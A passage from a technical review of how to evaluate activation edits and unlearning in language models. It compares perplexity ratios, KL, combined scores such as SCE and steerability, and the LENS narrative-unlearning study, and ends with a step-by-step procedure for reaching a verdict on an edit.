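where g_j is how much scaling the neuron would help with the target behaviour, F_j is how sharply KL on general text would rise, and λ is a constant that prevents extreme changes when F_j is close to zero. If two neurons would help equally but the denominator is four times as large for one of them, that neuron changes a quarter as much.

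To test whether KL is related to capability, Wu and colleagues doubled the activations of different groups of 8,000 neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The groups that raised KL more also tended to reduce capability more. This supports using KL to compare similar edits to the same model, but a test of one type of edit on one model can't establish a general cutoff. Wu and colleagues describe KL as a proxy for performance, not a direct guarantee of it.

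They also compared CANS with other methods for making the model refuse harmful requests. In the table, capability is the average score on MMLU, IFEval and a set of reasoning tasks.

| Method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Successful harmful requests | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.00% | 68.87 |
| AurA | 0.00% | 12.25 |
| CANS-Grad-Only | 1.25% | 60.31 |
| CANS | 1.00% | 65.31 |

AurA, a method originally designed to reduce toxic language, got a perfect suppression score but removed most of the model's capability. The same happened on Qwen3-4B, where AurA reduced successful harmful requests to zero and capability fell from 74.48 to 13.88.

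CANS-Grad-Only doesn't use KL, and it lost more than twice as much capability as CANS for about the same suppression. However, it also scales all its chosen neurons by the same amount, which could explain some of the difference. The capability loss is also an average over three tests, so the 3.56-point fall with CANS could mean that one test fell by 10.7 points and the other two didn't change.

KL figures from different papers may be in different units. Wu and colleagues calculate KL over a whole continuation, and one of their settings for Qwen3-4B allows an estimated KL of up to 1.67, which would average about 0.017 per token over a 100-token continuation. Anyone who reports a KL should therefore say whether it is per token or per continuation, which text it was calculated on, and which model's probabilities weight the average.

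### Testing the checks themselves

Researchers have begun to test evaluation metrics on models known to have been trained with or without certain knowledge. As described earlier, Dorna and colleagues measured how well 12 suppression scores told the two groups apart. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) expanded the comparison to 20 scores. It also used 150 unlearned models to check whether each score stayed reliable after 4-bit compression or one more round of training on the forgotten material. The paper's own score, UDS, came first overall, but the same researchers designed the score and chose the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

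*Open-MMUnlearning* also checks how reliable its scores are after compression or retraining. All three projects test whether a score can detect knowledge. Researchers could use the same design to find out whether perplexity, KL or an exam can detect damage. They would need, for example, 30 edited models that still work well and 30 with known damage. Pairing each working model with each damaged one gives 900 pairs. If the damaged model had the higher perplexity ratio in 810 pairs and the lower ratio in the rest, the ratio's AUROC would be 0.90.

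The damaged models should include mild cases, because almost any check can detect complete collapse. The researchers would also need a separate way to decide which models are damaged, such as a large set of written tasks graded by people. If they sorted the models by MMLU score, MMLU would look like a perfect check.

This would also help set cutoffs. For each suppression score, Dorna and colleagues choose the threshold that classifies the most models correctly. Doing the same for perplexity or KL would give a cutoff based on known damage, though that cutoff might not transfer to a different model or type of edit.

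### Cost, sensitivity and blind spots

| Check | Cost | Most sensitive to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio | Low: both models read the same text | Broad damage to next-word prediction | Changes that cancel out, loops, abilities the text doesn't require |
| One-token exam | Low to moderate: one short run per question or option | Lost knowledge in the subjects it covers | Problems that appear during writing, equal numbers of gained and lost answers |
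| Long-answer test | High: many generated tokens, often with a judge | Loops, failed reasoning, ignored instructions | Small losses if there are few questions, topics it doesn't cover |
| Changed answers | Same as the exam, plus a repeat run of the original | Small shifts on close questions | Whether a change matters, problems outside the exam |
| KL divergence | Slightly higher than perplexity | Any shift in predictions on the chosen text | Loops, changes on other prompts, whether a shift is harmful |
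| Total variation | Same as KL | How many top tokens changed | Same as KL |

Generating long answers takes by far the most computing time. Herbster and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model generated about 16 tokens per second on four H100 processors. At that speed, generating 80 answers of 2,048 tokens one at a time would take 2.8 hours, though processing several at once would be faster.

Measuring KL mainly requires extra storage. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, saving every probability at 25,600 positions takes about 6.6 gigabytes, at two bytes per probability. To save space, Almeida Felicio kept only the original model's top 64 tokens at each position and combined the rest into one group. Using the full vocabulary would have raised KL by a median of only 0.3%.

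## Combining the checks into one verdict

An edited model might have a perplexity ratio of 1.03, lose two points on an exam and loop in 4% of its replies. Researchers have to combine numbers like these with the suppression score to decide whether the edit worked. They do this in four main ways, and the choice of method can change which edit looks best.

### Pass-all rules, products, harmonic means and plots

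A pass-all rule sets a limit for each check and accepts an edit only if it meets every one. Lee and colleagues used a rule of this kind, with four requirements, in their privacy experiments. Dorna and colleagues used a simpler one, keeping only models that had forgotten enough and had lost at most 20% of their general performance. Under a pass-all rule, an excellent result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. But ratios of 1.049 and 1.051 get opposite verdicts if the limit is 1.05. The rule also doesn't rank the edits that pass, and it gets stricter with every check added. If a good edit has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent checks, it passes all six only 74% of the time.

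A product multiplies suppression by preservation, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a zero on either makes the whole score zero. In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, introduced a steerability score that multiplies the two for each reply separately. For an ablation,

steerability = (1/n) × sum over all n replies of (1 − M) × Q

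where M is 1 if the reply shows the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and Q is 1 if the reply is coherent and 0 if it isn't. A reply therefore counts only when the behaviour is absent and the answer is coherent.

The steerability score multiplies before averaging, and the order matters. Suppose half of the replies lack the concept, and only those replies are incoherent. Multiplying the two averages would give 0.25, but the steerability score is zero because no reply passes both checks.

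The score doesn't subtract the unedited model's baseline, so researchers should report that too. A fluent refusal also counts as a success, unless refusal is the behaviour the edit is meant to remove.

The harmonic mean of several scores is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that steer a model towards a concept, uses it to combine three grades from 0 to 2, which another language model gives each reply for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. Grades of 1.8, 1.6 and 0.4 have an ordinary average of 1.27 but a harmonic mean of 0.82.

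*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the benchmark to suppression by replacing the concept grade c with 2 − c. A refusal then gets full marks for avoiding the concept and perhaps for fluency, but if it gets 0 for following the instruction, its overall score is 0. The paper also rewrites the test prompts to draw the concept out, because otherwise a reply that wouldn't have mentioned the concept even without suppression would look like a success.

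Telling the model to avoid the concept produced the best suppression scores in that experiment, between 1.26 and 1.45, compared with 0.83 to 1.21 for the activation edits. An instruction removes nothing from the model, so even a high combined score is weak evidence that an edit has removed a concept.

*AxBench* asks the judge for each grade separately. In earlier tests with a single combined prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also kept the grades separate for human raters, who graded fluency from the reply alone, then saw the instruction, then the concept, and couldn't go back. The study left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because text successfully steered towards them looks damaged. Ablation has the same problem, since a model that no longer used commas would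 probably lose marks for fluency.

A harmonic mean also depends heavily on which scores go into it. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on forgetting, usefulness and privacy, where privacy measures how closely the model resembles one retrained without the deleted text. GradDiff scored 0.97, 0.79 and 0.003, and its harmonic mean was 0.009, the lowest of the eight. When they left privacy out, its mean rose to 0.87, the highest. SimNPO had the highest mean of all three scores but would rank sixth without privacy. The retrained model's mean was only 0.58 with or without privacy.

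Adding a score can affect a comparison between methods as much as removing one. *MAxBench* (2026) also grades how varied the replies are, and including that grade narrowed the gap between prompting and a method based on factor analysis from 0.66 to 0.30.

Plotting suppression against damage at several strengths, as described earlier, avoids combining the scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends comparing the best points on each method's curve. A result is dominated, and can be discarded, if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Several results usually remain, and readers have to decide how much damage to accept for more suppression.

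### LENS and the useful middle of training

*Between Suppression and Collapse* (Makovska and Fletcher, July 2026) introduced Level-based Evaluation of Narrative Suppression (LENS). LENS tests narrative unlearning, which tries to stop a model from presenting a particular political explanation as credible. The paper targets two narratives, one that blames NATO's expansion for Russia's war against Ukraine and one that presents the United States as exploiting Taiwan and likely to abandon it.

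The experiment used Lapa, Gemma-12B, Qwen-14B and TAIDE-Gemma, four models with roughly 12 to 14 billion parameters each. The prompts were in English, Ukrainian, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, though not every model was good enough in every language. Some prompts were direct requests for the narrative, some attributed it to commentators, and some were requests to compare it with a competing explanation. Others replaced the countries with letters, as in "alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C."

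To build the training data, Makovska and Fletcher collected the original models' answers to the direct prompts and kept those that endorsed the narrative. They then trained each model away from these answers with four methods: plain gradient ascent, two versions of gradient ascent with a retention term, and negative preference optimization (NPO). They saved the model every 10 steps, up to step 260.

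To choose among the saved versions, they used the Suppression-Collapse Efficiency (SCE) score:

s = max(B − A, 0) / max(B, 1)

g = D / N

SCE = s(1 − g)²

Here B is the number of replies that gave the narrative before training, A is the number of usable replies that still give it, D is the number of degraded replies and N is the total. The relative suppression is s, and g is the share of degraded output. In the paper's example, 40 of 50 replies gave the narrative before training. After training, 10 still do and 5 are degraded, so s is 0.75, g is 0.10 and SCE is 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.608.

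The definition of "degraded" affects g. Makovska and Fletcher's checks flag replies that are empty, repetitive or unfinished when they reach the length limit. The human raters in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* were told to ignore a reply that stopped mid-sentence because of the limit. The same reply could therefore count as degraded in one study and acceptable in the other.

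For each training run, Makovska and Fletcher scored the checkpoints on only 15 prompts, read some of the outputs and chose one checkpoint. They then tested it on 150 prompts, including those 15. Most of the chosen checkpoints came from the middle of training. Early checkpoints often still gave the narrative, and late ones could suppress it mainly by producing broken answers. For each method and narrative, the median choice was between steps 150 and 180. Individual choices ranged from step 10 to step 260, so no fixed stopping point would have suited every run.

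The suppression carried over to prompts that weren't used to build the training data. In the main results, the number of replies giving the NATO narrative fell by 74% on direct prompts and 70% on comparisons. For the Taiwan narrative, it fell by 77% and 58%. None of the four methods was clearly best. One of the methods with a retention term had the highest SCE on the Taiwan narrative (0.56) and the lowest on the NATO narrative (0.45).

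Every method also failed outright when Qwen answered in Traditional Chinese. The Taiwan narrative appeared in 64 of 150 replies before training and in 88 to 103 afterward. SCE is zero in all four cases, the same as for an edit that changes nothing.

When prompts used letters in place of country names, the models sometimes named the real countries and gave the narrative anyway. The number of such replies rose from 0 to 43 for NATO and from 40 to 68 for Taiwan, out of 27,720 each. These replies were rare, but they suggest that the association had survived in some of the models.

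The counts are approximate because a classifier did most of the labelling. Makovska and Fletcher compared it with one person's labels on 381 answers. The person agreed with 74% of the classifier's "endorses the narrative" labels, and the classifier found 76% of the answers the person had labelled that way. The 381 answers came from the original models, so the classifier's accuracy on the trained models' replies could differ.

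### Two results from Lapa under each rule

Makovska and Fletcher's English-language results for Lapa on the Taiwan narrative show how much the combining rule matters. The original model gave the narrative in 64 of 150 replies. Plain gradient ascent reduced this to 0, with 35 degraded replies. NPO reduced it to 15, with 9 degraded. The table applies several rules to these counts.

| Rule | Gradient ascent | NPO | Better result |
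|---|---|---|---|
| At least half suppressed and at most 10% degraded | Fails | Passes | NPO |
| Simple product, s(1 − g) | 0.77 | 0.72 | Gradient ascent |
| SCE, s(1 − g)² | 0.59 | 0.68 | NPO |
| Harmonic mean of s and 1 − g | 0.87 | 0.84 | Gradient ascent |
| Steerability | 0.77 | 0.84 | NPO |
| Plot of s against g | 100%, 23% | 77%, 6% | Neither dominates |

Squaring the penalty is enough to reverse the ranking. Gradient ascent removed the narrative from 15 more replies than NPO but broke 26 more, and whether that's worthwhile depends on what the model is for. The square in SCE is one reasonable way to weigh removal against breakage, but the problem doesn't require it.

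An edit can also raise its SCE score through damage alone. If an edit breaks a random share g of the replies and has no other effect, the number of usable replies with the narrative falls by the same share, so s equals g. The score is then g(1 − g)², which peaks at 0.15 when a third of the replies are broken. The steerability score would fall below the untouched model's in this case, because every coherent reply without the narrative either stays the same or breaks.

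SCE has no separate penalty for refusals. Makovska and Fletcher treat refusal as a failure and report it separately, but a model that politely declined every prompt would have an SCE of 1.00 if the researcher didn't count those replies as degraded.

### An SCE of 1.000 with a perplexity ratio of 118

SCE depends entirely on replies to prompts about the target, so Makovska and Fletcher also measured MMLU, and log-loss and KL on retained answers (fixed reference answers that the model should still find likely). The table shows their selected English versions. The perplexity ratios follow from the rise in log-loss.

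| Model and narrative | SCE | Change in MMLU | Rise in log-loss (nats per token) | Perplexity ratio | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NATO | 0.646 | −0.010 | 1.217 | 3.4 | 0.549 |
| Gemma, Taiwan | 0.982 | −0.010 | 0.099 | 1.10 | 0.163 |
| Lapa, NATO | 0.929 | −0.020 | 4.697 | 110 | 1.490 |
| Lapa, Taiwan | 0.677 | −0.007 | 3.544 | 35 | 0.142 |
| Qwen, NATO | 0.871 | −0.007 | 0.069 | 1.07 | 0.184 |
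| Qwen, Taiwan | 0.065 | +0.007 | 0.125 | 1.13 | 0.004 |
| TAIDE, NATO | 0.218 | −0.007 | 5.471 | 238 | 1.334 |
| TAIDE, Taiwan | 1.000 | −0.013 | 4.770 | 118 | 0.586 |

The number of TAIDE replies containing the Taiwan narrative fell from 61 to 0, and none of its 150 replies was degraded, which gives a perfect SCE. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.013, but log-loss on the retained answers rose by 4.77 nats per token, a perplexity ratio of about 118.

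Several results make general collapse unlikely. The published MMLU changes are consistent with a 300-question test, in which case the model lost a net four correct answers. Its score on Belebele, a reading test, didn't change. A collapsed model couldn't have written the printed replies, which are fluent paragraphs, mostly about Taiwan's importance to the semiconductor industry.

The change isn't narrow either. The edit is supposed to leave the retained answers unaffected. For a 20-token answer, an average rise of 4.77 nats per token adds up to about 95 nats, which is too much to blame on one or two unusual words. The training method was plain gradient ascent, with no retention term to keep these answers likely.

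A change of style could explain part of the increase in perplexity. The prompts specified one or two sentences. The original model's four printed replies each have two, while the trained model's four each have three and use more elaborate language. If the trained model now gives short, direct answers less often in general, short reference answers would become much less likely even where it retains the content. The original model's perplexity on these answers was only about 1.9, so their wording is probably close to its own, which would make the perplexity ratio unusually sensitive to style.

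Gemma shows something similar on a smaller scale. Its NATO version has a ratio of 3.4 and no degraded replies, but it answers one question with "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." The sentence is clumsy and hard to follow, though not gibberish.

Broad drift without collapse therefore seems the best description of the TAIDE result, though four printed replies are weak evidence. It would help to measure the ratio on ordinary human text and to read new replies to the retained prompts. If those replies are correct but worded differently, the damage is mostly to style. If they are wrong, the model has lost abilities, and neither SCE nor the two exams detected the loss.

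KL can't settle the verdict, because it can rank models differently from the perplexity ratio. Lapa's Taiwan version has a lower KL than Gemma's (0.142 compared with 0.163) but a much higher perplexity ratio (35 compared with 1.10). In the TAIDE case, the probability of a typical retained token fell from about 0.53 to 0.0045. That drop alone implies a KL of at least 2.2 at that position, but the published average is 0.586, so the two measures probably cover different tokens.

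With a cutoff of 1.05 on the retained answers, all eight versions would fail. At 1.15, three would pass, but one, Qwen on the Taiwan narrative, showed hardly any suppression. The other two are the ones Makovska and Fletcher mark as combining a high SCE with low drift.

### An invented example with four settings

In this invented example, a researcher has 100 prompts, and the unedited model shows the target concept in 80 of its replies. The edit switches off an SAE feature that is active mainly where the concept appears, so the edit rarely acts on the held-out text. The researcher tries four strengths, from A, the weakest, to D. For B and C, the researcher also makes changes of the same size at the same tokens along 20 random directions, and averages the results.

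| Setting | Replies with the concept | Degraded replies | Perplexity ratio | Replies with the concept, random control | SCE | Steerability | Harmonic mean of s and 1 − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | – | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A | 60 | 0 | 1.01 | – | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 1.03 | 74 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1.04 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| D | 0 | 70 | 6 | – | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

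C comes first on all three combined scores and also passes a perplexity gate at 1.05. But at that strength, random directions remove the concept from 70 of the 80 replies, and the chosen feature removes it from only 75. Disturbing those tokens that much is evidently enough to remove the concept, whatever the direction. The perplexity ratio stays low because neither edit has much effect on the held-out text.

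At setting B, the chosen feature removes the concept from 68 of 80 replies, and random directions remove it from only 6. B leaves slightly more of the concept in place than C does, but nearly all of B's effect depends on the direction. The extra suppression, which is the share of replies that keep the concept under random directions minus the share that keep it under the chosen feature, is (74 − 12)/80 = 0.78 for B and (10 − 5)/80 = 0.06 for C.

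D has a harmonic mean of 0.46, higher than A's 0.40, even though 70 of its 100 replies are unusable. A harmonic mean is close to zero only when one of its parts is, and 30% of D's replies are still usable. SCE ranks A above D because it squares the penalty.

### Reaching a verdict step by step

The procedure below gives one of five verdicts: targeted, collapsed, nonspecific, no real effect or undetermined. It uses a pass-all rule, because a combined score can let strong suppression make up for a failed control.

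1. Fix the target, the tests, the held-out text and the limits before measuring anything. In the example, the edit must remove at least half of the concept, keep the upper confidence bound on the ratio below 1.05 and leave fewer than 10% of replies degraded. As in *AxBench*, choose the strength on half of the prompts and keep the other half for the verdict.

2. Score the untouched model and the dummy models. If the untouched model rarely shows the concept, or if a dummy passes every check, the verdict is undetermined until the tests improve.

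3. Check that the edit acts on the held-out text. If it rarely does, as in the example, add text that triggers it but isn't about the concept, and apply the cutoff to that text separately.

4. Look for collapse with the perplexity ratio, a repetition check and a test with long answers. If written replies or general abilities break down, the verdict is collapsed. Setting D stops here. If only the ratio fails, as with TAIDE, look for another cause, such as damage at the first token or a change of style. The verdict is undetermined until the researcher finds one and shows that it's harmless or corrects it.

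5. Measure suppression relative to the untouched model. Include reworded and indirect prompts, and count refusals separately. If suppression falls short of the minimum, or the concept returns when somebody asks in a different way, the verdict is no real effect. Setting A stops here because it removes only a quarter of the concept. The fall from 80 to 60 probably isn't chance, but it's too small for the purpose.

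6. Run at least 20 random controls of the same size at the same positions. If they suppress the concept about as well, the verdict is nonspecific. Setting C stops here.

7. Ask questions about neighbouring topics, opposites and harmless uses of the same words. If the edit clearly damages these too, the verdict is also nonspecific.

8. If the edit has passed every check, the verdict is targeted. If any result is too close to its limit for the sample to decide, the verdict is undetermined.

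B can get the verdict "targeted" if it also passes the checks on text that triggers the edit, the neighbouring questions and the prompts held out in step 1.

The collapse test comes before the suppression test because a broken model's suppression score isn't worth interpreting. This order also saves the researcher from running 20 random controls for an edit that has already failed.

Small samples will often lead to "undetermined". With 100 replies, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the degraded share is 4.7% for B, which had one degraded reply, and 7.6% for C, which had three. Both are below the 10% limit. With a 5% limit, C would already have been undetermined at step 4.

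The random controls in step 6 should measure degradation as well as suppression. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found one kind of broken output in 7 of 72 replies when it suppressed a group of features together, but in only 6 of 2,400 replies when it used random directions of matched size, so the damage came from those particular directions and not just from the size of the change. If the model's writing stays intact under a random control, that is not evidence that it will stay intact under the chosen edit.

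By this procedure, even the best LENS result is undetermined. The Taiwan version of Gemma gave the Taiwan narrative in 1 reply, down from 57, with no degraded output, and its ratio of 1.10 would pass a cutoff of 1.15. But Makovska and Fletcher didn't compare it with a control edit. Their method changes the weights through training, so a suitable control would be to train the same model away from its answers on an unrelated subject for the same number of steps, then count how often it still gives the Taiwan narrative.
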